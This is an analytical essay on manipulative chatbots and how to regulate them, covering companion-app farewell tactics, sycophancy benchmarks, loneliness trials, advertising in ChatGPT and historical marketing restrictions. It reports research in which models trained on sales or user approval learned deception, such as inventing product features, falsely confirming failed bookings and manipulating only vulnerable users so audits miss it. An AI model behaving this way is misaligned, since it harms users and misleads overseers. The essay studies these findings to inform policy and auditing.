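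All 14 models are now old. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, four of them released in September 2026, on 969 opening messages that ChatGPT users had written or that the researchers had adapted from real ones. The researchers checked each answer against rules that forbid, among other things, flattery, presenting the chatbot as a replacement for human relationships, and "engagement hooks", which are tactics that extend a conversation beyond what the user asked for.

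| Model | Share of checks violated |
|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models | About 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% |

Only 19 months separate the two Grok models, so a developer can reduce this behaviour quickly if it tries. The rates overstate how often it occurs in everyday use, because the researchers included a check only if at least one of three older models had failed it. The overall rates also combine nine rules, so a model with a good total may still do badly on one of them. Across all 26 models, the rate was 63% for offering the chatbot in place of human relationships and 54% for flattery, the fault that OpenAI acknowledged in a 2025 update of GPT-4o.

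Neither benchmark can show whether a companion app is manipulative. The firm's instructions, its characters and any further training may affect the app's behavior more than the underlying model does, so the auditor has to test the finished product.

### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

Whether the extra time harms people is separate from whether the firm used manipulation to get it, but harm matters under both the EU's ban on manipulative AI and the American test of unfairness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most cited trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to one of three types of conversation.

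People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, saw other people less and depended on the chatbot more. The regression coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4), −0.05 for socialising (0 to 5) and 0.10 for emotional dependence (1 to 5). *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, combined this trial with an analysis of use on ChatGPT itself. In both the trial and the analysis, signs of dependence appeared mainly among heavy users, such as the top tenth, while most people used the chatbot in fairly neutral or practical ways.

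These results don't show that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot at random, but participants chose how long to talk to it. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may feel lonelier and chat more, and adjusting for her loneliness at the start won't account for that. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused the slight average fall in loneliness over the month.

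Fang and colleagues did randomise who got the engaging voice and who got text, and the results give firms a reasonable defence. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and after adjusting for time spent, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent. So a design that raises engagement need not raise dependence. However, the adjustment makes the comparison less reliable because the design itself changed how much time people spent. The advantage also faded among heavy users.

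Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B that differed in warmth. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers set each version's warmth with a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal calculations. At one extreme the model was formal and distant, and at the other it joked, simulated feelings and confided in the user.

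The trial measured how much people liked the chatbot separately from how much they wanted it. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Users of the warm versions reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, warmth had made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers who train models on reactions to single conversations will overestimate how much people like warmth in the long run.

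They also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as an early sign of dependency. That share covers all five versions, and some of it may be noise in people's weekly ratings, so the difference between versions is a better measure. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about personal and emotional topics, the difference was one more for every 11 people.

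Observational studies follow people for longer but are more prone to self-selection. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people had less human contact. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% who didn't return, but nobody knows how those people were doing. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness, and any link was indirect, through problematic use such as compulsive chatting. Users with smaller social networks spent more time on companions, though the study couldn't establish which came first.

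Other studies find benefits. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment in which a companion relieved loneliness more than YouTube or journaling and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a human peer helped more than texting with a companion. Companions can relieve loneliness in the short term and still lead to dependence in the long term, since the experiments that find relief mostly measure how people feel soon after a chat.

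### A procedure for judging a retention tactic

An auditor should start by logging users' attempts to leave. Most conversations end without a typed goodbye, so the log should also include users who close the app mid-conversation or ask to cancel. An outside auditor who relies on test accounts should keep some of them running for weeks to see how the product treats an established user. Two people should then code the product's replies against a fixed list of tactics. They should also check whether a promised "one more thing" ever arrives, since it is deceptive to promise something that doesn't exist.

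An audit's precision depends on its sample size. If about a quarter of a product's replies to goodbyes are manipulative, testing 200 goodbyes gives a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points. If the auditor finds no manipulative replies in 200, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 per million goodbyes.

Next, the firm randomly assigns users to either the existing product or a version that differs only in saying a plain goodbye. Random assignment gives both groups a similar mix of lonely and contented people, which removes the self-selection that weakens the studies of heavy use. The auditor compares how long users stay after saying goodbye, how many have to repeat it, how many return the next day and week, and how many cancel. The comparison should run for at least four weeks, since the appeal of warm chatbots faded over that period in the British trial. Firms that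 tune their products by experiment may already have such data, and a regulator with investigative powers can demand it. Anyone else has to build a replica, whose users will lack the attachment that real users have to their companion.

The auditor also needs to know whether users endorse the extra time. A researcher independent of the firm can ask them, the day after a prolonged conversation and again at the end of the test, whether they would rather have stopped when they said goodbye. Both groups should get the same questions, which shouldn't mention manipulation. Users can also state at the start how much time they want to spend, as Carroll and colleagues suggested, which gives a standard the product hasn't yet influenced. Attached users may defend a companion as people defend a difficult partner, so their later answers shouldn't be the only evidence.

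Finally, the auditor should analyse minors and heavy users separately, because an average over mostly casual users can hide serious effects on a few people. The auditor should identify heavy users by how much they used the product before the test began. If the auditor goes by use during the test, the group will include people who became heavy users because of the tactic, and the heavy users of the two versions will no longer be comparable.

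De Freitas and colleagues tested adults and name adolescents as an open question, but teenagers use AI companions too. In a survey of 1,060 teenagers cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support. Exposing children to a suspect tactic to see whether it works would be unethical, but a firm can remove the tactic for a random half of the minors who already encounter it. It should change only the farewell, because users grieve when a companion's personality changes, as they did after Replika dropped erotic role-play.

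| After the firm removes the tactic | What users say about the extra time | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Users leave sooner | Most would rather have stopped | The tactic held them against their wishes |
| Users leave sooner | Most were glad to have stayed | The case is weak, unless the tactic relied on a falsehood |
| Only minors or heavy users leave sooner | Those users would rather have stopped | The finding applies to those groups |
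| Nothing changes | Any answer | The tactic adds no engagement, though it may still be wrong in itself |

### What counts against a finding of manipulation

Some of the replies in the audit are things a friend might say, such as "You're leaving already?" Complaints about leaving too soon were the largest category, and without them the average across the five apps would fall from 37% to about a quarter. That is still a lot, but a regulator who relies on the higher figure should expect the objection that it includes ordinary pleasantries. Participants rated such a complaint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them significantly more inclined to quit.

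A user may also have asked for the behaviour. Someone who sets up a role-play with a jealous vampire has little reason to object when the character acts jealous, and Huang and colleagues allow an informed adult to override each of their rules in this way. The user's request is a weaker defence when they pick a popular character from the front page without knowing how it will behave at bedtime, and it shouldn't be a defence at all when the user is a minor.

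A product's failure to improve wellbeing isn't evidence of manipulation either, since a month of television probably wouldn't improve it. Long conversations are also weak evidence on their own. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from users who reported psychological harm and found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. But people who are enjoying a romance also talk for longer.

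Users' reports of benefit deserve weight because only users know what the companionship is like. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults described AI companions that had helped them through a breakup with a friend or a breakdown before an exam. One said her companion had made her better at taking her medication. Another had stopped medication and therapy because he felt his companion helped him manage stress. A doctor might disagree with his decision, and his account alone doesn't establish who is right. Interviews like these are also more likely to reach people who stayed with their companions than people who left.

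These reports are better evidence for the product than for any particular tactic. A woman can benefit from an hour's conversation every evening and gain nothing from the plea to stay that follows it. If the benefit depended on the plea, users who got a plain goodbye would report less relief when the two versions were compared. Without such a result, a firm can fairly cite its users' gratitude to argue against a ban on AI companions, but not to defend begging users to stay.

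## Choosing what to restrict

Stopping a companion chatbot from pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye restricts one technique and leaves the product on sale. A regulator or developer could also restrict the training signal that taught the model to plead, how advertisers' money enters the conversation, which users the product serves, which subjects it discusses, or the model's overall ability to persuade. Each choice leaves different kinds of business unaffected and fails in a different way.

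| What the limit applies to | What it stops | Commerce it leaves alone | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Models learning to manipulate because it raises sales or approval | Selling, advertising and measuring results | Outsiders can't see the training, and firms can tune a product without it |
| Technique | Named tactics, such as false scarcity | Honest persuasion | Models use some tactics uninstructed and can learn new ones |
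| Structure | Payment that tilts the assistant's advice | Labelled ads beside the answer | Sponsors get in through instructions or outside tools |
| User group or setting | Selling to people who are easy to exploit, or where mistakes cost most | Most retail | Firms have to guess who is vulnerable |
| Capability | Every use of the skill, including fraud | Very little | Other developers' models still have the skill |

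### Training for sales, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) measured what models learn when they are trained on an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote two versions each of sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini then played 20 customers, voters or readers with different personalities, who each picked the version they preferred.

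El and Zou trained the model to imitate the winning version. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both versions. They then matched each trained model against the same model before this training on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to look for misleading content. The table gives the results for the variant.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
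|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model invented a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description did not mention. When participants in El and Zou's study compared pairs of descriptions, they chose the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. They only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and spent no money.

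El and Zou's sales result is weaker than their abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3-point gain, misleading pitches rose only from 2.28% to 2.41%, or about one extra in every 800. That is too few to explain the gain, so most of it must have come from something else in the writing. Qwen became more deceptive without selling noticeably more. A firm could therefore probably penalise false claims in training and keep most of the benefit, although El and Zou did not try this. They checked the pitches only for misrepresentation, so a model that learned to leave out a product's faults could have passed.

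### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already found worse behaviour with a different signal. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In simulated therapy it learned to encourage drug use and theft, because users who wanted encouragement gave it a thumbs-up.

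When only 2% of the simulated users would reward bad advice, the model also learned to recognise them from clues in their background, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. An auditor who tested such a product with 100 randomly chosen users would have about a one-in-eight chance of including none of the vulnerable ones.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though the model did better on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward manipulation, so the results can't show how many real people would.

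OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in a real product. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

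Some of OpenAI's expert testers had sensed before the release that something was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, and users liked the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called that "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it had trained and released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted, since its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy.

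The episode is only indirect evidence of commercial pressure. OpenAI's account lists ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among its A/B test measures but mentions no target for time spent or return visits, so it doesn't prove that the company was trying to increase engagement. However, OpenAI gave more weight to a measure of what users liked than to the doubts of people employed to notice bad behaviour, and a company that depends on users coming back has good reason to trust such a measure. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception even when A/B tests look good.

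A ban on training with user approval would be too crude, because a thumbs-down often reveals a real mistake. OpenAI used the ratings as one signal among several. A better rule would require any firm that trains a model on approval, sales or time spent to measure how often the model uses manipulative cues (recognisable techniques such as guilt, false urgency or empty promises) before and after that training, include vulnerable users in the test, and hold back the release if the rate rises. The firm could still sell and track its sales.

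The rule would have to cover more than training, because other methods also select for whatever works. A retailer could get a similar effect without retraining the chatbot by having a second model choose its replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. The retailer could also try many sets of instructions on customers and keep the one that sells most.

### Banning named techniques

A ban on specific tactics restricts less commerce, since a shop can keep tuning its assistant as long as the assistant doesn't invent deadlines or shame customers. But models use some of these tactics without instruction. Llama misrepresented the product in 2.3% of its pitches even before El and Zou trained it to sell. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 sales conversations would misrepresent its product in about 2,300 of them without intending to.

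Few shops would risk using a chatbot if the law treated each of those conversations as an offence, but a ban on deliberate use alone would do nothing about any of them. A workable ban would forbid firms to instruct or train a model to use the listed tactics, and would limit how often those tactics appear anyway. The limit should be lower for a chatbot that sells loans than for one that sells headphones.

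An auditor can check such a limit by sampling conversations. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations with no banned tactic, which is feasible if software reads them all and people check a sample. Firms can almost completely prevent some tactics. For example, a shop can do this for false scarcity by letting the assistant mention stock levels only by inserting a figure from the warehouse database.

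It is harder to stop one manipulative tactic from replacing another. Filtering sometimes led Williams and colleagues' model to manipulate more subtly, and banning a list of cues could do the same to a product that a firm keeps tuning for sales. A companion app that stopped making needy appeals when users say goodbye could instead promise "one more thing". Auditors should therefore also check the tactic's intended effect, such as how long users stay after saying goodbye, and investigate if it persists once the listed cues are gone.

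### Keeping paid promotion out of the answer

A structural limit keeps advertisers from steering the assistant's advice but lets the firm earn money from labelled ads. ChatGPT is the largest test of this approach. OpenAI announced in January 2026, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that it would show ads to users of its free and $8-a-month Go plans, but not on its more expensive plans. When the American test began in February, OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it would label ads, set them apart visually and not let them influence answers.

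The ad still depends on the conversation. Zhang, Fei and Xiao (2026) explain in *CHO-Bench* that an advertiser can give OpenAI "context hints", plain-language notes on what it sells, who might want it and when. ChatGPT uses these notes and the conversation to rank the ads. The ads then compete in an auction that takes relevance into account, and the winner pays a price based on the runner-up's bid. In one case, a user who asked how to build muscle saw an ad for high-protein meal kits.

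Zhang and colleagues tested hints on stand-ins for OpenAI's ranking system and found that they moved an ad up by about 0.6 to 1.2 places on average. An advertiser can use a hint to target someone's situation without seeing a personal profile, so a rule that restricts only profiles would miss this kind of targeting.

OpenAI keeps a public record of changes in its *Ad policies*, which it revised seven times between April and November 2026.

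| 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| February | The test starts, with no ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" |
| April | OpenAI stops automatically blocking ads in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice |
| July | It clarifies which health and finance advertisers are eligible, and in which countries |
| August | It allows ads for legal services in the US |
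| September | It clarifies that it may refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |
| November | It gives more detail on the conversations it keeps free of ads |

OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers has not changed, but its rules on where ads can appear and who can buy them have, and most of those rule changes loosened the limits. OpenAI did not update its February statement to match. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out the difference in August. A regulator that accepts a company's voluntary limits should therefore ask for notice of changes and not rely on the launch announcement.

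Outside researchers found that ads in ChatGPT were clearly separate from its answers and mostly promoted a company, not a particular product. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports the audit by Emma Lurie and three colleagues, published in August 2026. They created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 conversations.

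That audit recorded about three ads per 100 conversations. SE Ranking, a firm that sells ad-tracking software, found ads for 26% of 50,006 prompts in July, according to Search Engine Journal. SE Ranking used only commercial prompts, which probably explains most of the difference.

Neither study shows that advertising money has no effect on the answers. An auditor could test this by asking the same shopping questions on an ad-free plan and on the free plan, using the same model. If advertisers' products appeared more often in the free plan's answers, the separation between ads and answers would have failed, even if every ad was labeled.

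### How other companies handle ads

Anthropic refuses all ads. It argued in *Claude is a space to think* in February 2026 that even ads kept separate from the answers of its assistant, Claude, would give it a reason to increase the time people spend with Claude, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It added that advertising incentives tend to grow once a company introduces them. OpenAI's changes are consistent with that prediction, though they concern the reach of the ads, not the length of conversations.

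Google puts ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, and draws them from advertisers' existing search campaigns. Microsoft shows paid ads in its Copilot assistant separately from the answer. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), no company has publicly documented an open auction for space inside the generated text. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT for Free and Go users* reported that Google was denying plans for ads in its Gemini assistant in February.

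Meta uses people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the ads they see on its other services, a practice it announced in October 2025. It said it would exclude conversations on subjects such as health, religion and politics. Separating ads from answers does not prevent this use of conversations, because the ads appear in a different app.

### Where separation breaks down

These policies cover the companies' own ads, but much commercial persuasion will happen in products that other businesses build on their models, and those businesses can steer the assistant through instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits experiments by Wu and colleagues, who gently instructed 23 models to favour sponsored products. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much.

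In the paper's tests, the most effective extra request from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Few shoppers will think to ask for this. A rule could instead require any assistant that claims to compare products to show a table by default, with the same facts about each product. That would also deal with the headphone seller whose assistant mentions only its rivals' faults.

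Paid content can also arrive through outside tools. An AI agent that compares prices or plans a trip uses other companies' software. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measured the ads that some of these tools include in their results. A developer that keeps its own ads out of its answers could still pass on somebody else's. The agent would need instructions to treat paid results as ads, and the tool would need to mark them in a way software can recognise.

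Rules should keep payment from affecting an assistant's advice, because labels are not enough. Salvi and colleagues found that sponsorship labels barely reduced the effect of an assistant that steered users.

### Vulnerable users and sensitive subjects

Limits for particular users or subjects apply where manipulation does the most damage and leave most shopping unrestricted. OpenAI shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be under 18. It also bans political ads, as well as any ads in conversations about serious personal hardship, such as grief, loneliness, severe money problems or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT itself. The rule on emotional dependence keeps OpenAI from earning ad revenue from the attachment that companion apps profit from, although an attached user may still pay for a subscription.

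It is hard to recognise the people who need protection. Since April, OpenAI has looked at a person's circumstances more than at the topic. Approved lenders in the US can advertise personal loans, but not in a conversation that reveals serious financial hardship. This is better than a ban on the whole subject, which would keep ordinary borrowers from seeing a cheaper loan. But many people who ask about loans are in trouble and don't mention it, and the software can detect hardship only from what they type. OpenAI does prohibit ads for debt settlement and credit repair, whose customers are nearly all in difficulty. Banning ads for products that sell mainly to people in distress avoids the need to guess a user's circumstances.

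Lurie and colleagues found another reason to look at who sees ads. The odds that a simulated account received an ad fell by about 2% for every $1,000 of additional household income. At that rate, an account with $50,000 more income would have odds about 64% lower. The researchers could not tell whether this came from advertisers' choices, the conversations or something else in the system. A limit on ads in sensitive conversations would not change this pattern, because it applies to the subject and not to the person's income.

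Protecting vulnerable users also requires information about them. A firm that can detect loneliness in order to withhold an ad can use the same signals to sell a companion subscription, so the rule should forbid using them for marketing. The case for limits by group is strongest for children, because the law already treats them differently and few firms would publicly defend manipulating them.

### Withholding the skill from everyone

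The broadest limit would make the model itself worse at persuasion. A developer could train it to refuse persuasive tasks, cap the number of claims it makes in a conversation, or keep it off the market. Only limits on the model itself would work against a fraudster who ignores rules about products and has no other strong model.

Limiting a model's ability to persuade is the least targeted option, because it would affect charities, health agencies and honest shops as well as fraudsters. If an American government required the limit, it would also have to defend the requirement under the First Amendment.

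The benefit of withholding persuasive skill is uncertain, too, because fraudsters can download a small open model and make it more persuasive by adding a second model to choose its replies. If a developer weakened its model, honest customers would lose the ability, while determined criminals would switch to another model. Withholding the skill makes sense for a model that reaches Google's critical capability level for manipulation, if its developer is ahead of its rivals. Below that level, limits on products and their methods have fewer drawbacks and address most of the commercial harm.

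### Why a firm that abstains can lose

A firm that wants to sell honestly may not be able to afford to. Suppose, using invented figures, that two shops sell similar goods through AI assistants and each earns $100,000 a month if both sell plainly. If only one uses manipulative pressure, it takes $30,000 of profit from the other but loses $10,000 to refunds and complaints. If both do, the profits they take from each other cancel out and each still loses $10,000.

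| Monthly profit (first shop / second shop) | Second shop sells plainly | Second shop uses pressure |
|---|---|---|
| First shop sells plainly | $100,000 / $100,000 | $70,000 / $120,000 |
| First shop uses pressure | $120,000 / $70,000 | $90,000 / $90,000 |

The first shop earns $20,000 more by using pressure, whatever the second shop does. The second faces the same choice, so both use pressure and end up with $90,000 each. Both would prefer a rule that bound them equally. The expected penalty would need to exceed $20,000 a month, so if the authorities catch an offender in one month out of ten, the fine must exceed $200,000.

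The result depends on how many customers notice. If refunds and lost goodwill cost the shop more than the $30,000 it takes from its rival, pressure loses money and no rule is needed. A companion app has some reason to drop needy replies, which made users want to quit, but less reason to stop promising "one more thing". Common rules therefore matter most for tactics that customers don't notice or don't mind enough to leave.

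El and Zou warn of a "race to the bottom", but they compared trained models with untrained ones and did not simulate firms responding to each other over time, so their evidence supports the incentive more than the race. Consumer reactions to chatbot ads are mixed. Anthropic has used its refusal to run ads as a selling point, and its Super Bowl commercials drew warmer reactions online than OpenAI's, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. But 83% of the 409 users of AI answer services polled by Forrester said they would keep using free versions with ads.

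So a company that refuses ads gives up significant revenue and can't count on its rivals' users switching. *Just Ask for a Table* cites reports that OpenAI's ads reached an annual rate of about $100 million in revenue within six weeks. Refusing ads is easier for a company that earns most of its income from subscriptions and business customers than for one with hundreds of millions of free users.

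### Which limits need common rules

Firms can keep ads away from minors and people in crisis without waiting for a law. The lost revenue is probably small, and advertisers don't want to appear beside a conversation about suicide. But a company can loosen such limits on its own, as OpenAI did in April, so protection for children should not depend on company policy.

False claims and hidden payments are already illegal in most relevant jurisdictions. Honest sellers need enforcement more than new prohibitions, because an unenforced rule doesn't change what other sellers gain by breaking it. Keeping ads separate from answers is an intermediate case. The biggest chatbot companies chose to do it, but their business customers are numerous, write their own instructions and work out of public view. A shop that keeps its sponsor out of its chatbot's advice will lose sales to one that doesn't, so a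 separation rule has to cover both.

Common rules are most needed for limits on training objectives, because shoppers can't see whether a company has adopted such limits and so can't reward it. A retailer that stops tuning its assistant for sales gets no credit from shoppers, while its rivals keep the extra revenue. The duty to test and keep records should fall on whoever tunes the product, including a retailer that uses a free open model. If only large developers had this duty, their business customers would do the tuning instead.

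A limit on capability would need the widest agreement, covering developers in every major country and those who publish open models. If every developer weighed its rivals' weaker safeguards when deciding on a release, as Google's framework allows, the least cautious one would set the standard for all.

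## What earlier limits on selling cost firms

Firms that would accept a common rule on AI persuasion still want to know how much revenue they would lose. No such rule has been in force long enough to measure its effect, but governments, and in one case a phone maker, have restricted older ways of selling. The loss rate for each restriction is the share of revenue that sellers lose compared with what they would have earned without it. This rate will be close to zero if the restricted technique never worked. It can also be close to zero if the technique did work, but sellers can replace it or their rivals have to give it up too.

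### Subliminal advertising

In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that subliminal messages shown in a New Jersey cinema had raised popcorn sales by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. This alarmed the public, and Britain, Australia and later the EU banned subliminal messages in broadcasting. In 1962 Vicary admitted that he had collected too little data to mean anything. Later laboratory evidence is thin. In a 2006 Dutch experiment, subliminal flashes of an iced tea's brand name made people more likely to choose it, but only if they were already thirsty.

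Bans on subliminal advertising cost broadcasters nothing, because none of them earned money from it. The bans are therefore not evidence that limits on manipulation are cheap for firms, but they do suggest that the EU AI Act's ban on subliminal techniques will cost sellers very little.

### Cigarettes on television

President Nixon signed the American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising in April 1970, and it took effect on 2 January 1971, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. Cigarette makers had been spending $223 million on television and radio. In Business Review's *Banning advertising for cigarettes*, a commentary from the time, the speaker doubted that print could absorb that much money. He predicted that the companies' profits would rise significantly if sales held up, and suggested tobacco shares as a speculative investment.

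Tobacco companies' spending fell sharply after the advertising ban but passed its old level within five years, according to *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*. The paper's model attributes 74% of the rebound to industry dynamics, meaning how competition between the firms developed over time, and 26% to learning. Advertisements fell from 82% of tobacco marketing in 1970 to 21% in 1990, and promotions such as free samples and branded gifts took most of the rest, so the companies probably didn't keep what they saved on advertising for long.

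Cigarette sales increased at first after the ban on broadcast cigarette commercials. One reason may be that the ban also took anti-smoking messages off the air. Regulators had required stations to broadcast these to balance the commercials. A 1979 Cato Institute article called the ban one of the neater examples of an industry using regulation for its own purposes.

Another explanation is that the commercials had mostly moved smokers between brands. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) reports that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban, although before the ban it had stimulated competition between the firms. If so, the firms' advertising had mostly offset their rivals', and a rule that bound them all cost the industry little.

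The ban affected firms differently, however. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers were afterwards more sensitive to price and much more likely to keep buying the same brand. That helps established brands and hurts firms trying to launch new ones. The broadcasters that had sold the airtime were the clearest losers.

### Selling at the door and by phone

The FTC's cooling-off rule, in force since 1974, gives people three business days to cancel most purchases of $25 or more from a door-to-door seller. The seller can use any lawful pitch and loses only the sales that buyers cancel. Nobody seems to have measured sales before and after the rule. When the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed sellers decades later, most said that buyers rarely or never cancelled.

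The cooling-off rule appears to cost firms little, partly because it does little. Some buyers forget they can cancel or never learn of it, and anyone who still believes the salesman after three days has no reason to. A cooling-off period for AI sales would help customers who bought out of guilt or in a hurry, but not those whose chatbot had left out the product's faults.

The Do Not Call registry, which opened on 27 June 2003, lets Americans list phone numbers that most telemarketers may not call. Charities, political campaigns and companies calling their own customers are exempt. A federal appeals court upheld the registry against a First Amendment challenge in 2004, partly because each household chooses whether to join.

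Khim-Yong Goh, Kai-Lung Hui and Ivan Png report in *Privacy and Marketing Externalities* that 1% more registrations in the first wave of sign-ups to the do-not-call registry went with 3.1% more registrations later. Hui (2014), in *Should we set up do not call for person-to-person calls?*, explains that the registry separates people who don't want telemarketing offers from those who might. People who stay off the list may then get more calls, according to HKUST (2017), and this would give them a reason to join too.

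Telemarketers lost a smaller share of their sales than of their phone numbers, because the households that registered not to be called were less likely to buy. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of households registered and that they were half as likely to buy as the rest. Sellers would lose 40% of their numbers but only 25% of their sales, and they would save the cost of calling those households. A setting that let shoppers switch off an assistant's sales talk would probably work the same way, at least at first, because the shoppers who used it would be the ones least likely to buy.

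### Quebec's ban on advertising to children

Quebec has prohibited commercial advertising aimed at children under 13 since 1980, under sections 248 and 249 of its Consumer Protection Act, according to testimony to Canada's parliament from a health group, the Coalition québécoise sur la problématique du poids. In UBC News' *Quebec legislation reduces fast food consumption* (2012), the marketing researcher Tirtha Dhar says the ban cut households' fast-food consumption by as much as 13% a week. He and the economist Kathy Baylis estimate that annual purchases fell by US$88 million in 2010 dollars.

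Their figures come from a comparison between households, not from records before and after the ban. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, the comparison covered 1984 to 1992 and set French-speaking households against English-speaking ones, which the ban was less likely to affect. English-speaking families could watch more television from outside the province. The comparison assumes that the two groups' diets would otherwise have followed similar trends. It could understate the effect, since English-speaking children also saw fewer of these advertisements.

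Fast-food chains could still put children's promotions on packaging and in shop windows, but if the estimate is right, those were poor substitutes for television. Cigarettes were probably different because adult smokers would have bought some brand anyway, while a child who hasn't seen the commercial may not ask for the meal at all. So a limit that protects children from a persuasive AI product could reduce the whole market's sales, even if every competitor obeys it.

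### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple began requiring every iPhone app to ask permission before tracking a person across other companies' apps and websites. Roughly 80% to 85% of the people who saw the prompt refused, according to press reports and analytics firms cited in *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024). Before the change, if someone tapped a shoe ad on Facebook and then bought the shoes in the maker's own app, Meta could link the purchase to the ad through an identifier on the phone. Advertisers used that link to see which ads paid off, and Meta's system used it to learn whom to show them to. If the user refused, Meta could no longer use the identifier for either purpose.

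On 2 February 2022, Meta's chief financial officer, Dave Wehner, told investors that Apple's iOS privacy changes would reduce Meta's 2022 revenue by "on the order of $10 billion", according to a transcript published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). That was about 8.5% of Meta's 2021 revenue of nearly $118 billion. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Follow Up Call* (2022), its vice-president of finance, Susan Li, explained that the company had modelled what advertisers would gain and what Meta would earn with the old data and with the new. She acknowledged that other pressures on demand were hard to quantify.

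Meta had little reason to exaggerate the loss to its own shareholders, although it was also campaigning against Apple at the time. Its estimate was a one-year forecast, made while it was still rebuilding its advertising system to work with less data. Revenue fell by about 1% in 2022 and grew by about 16% in 2023. It might have grown faster with the old data, so some of the loss may have persisted, but the first-year loss is a poor guide to the long-term loss.

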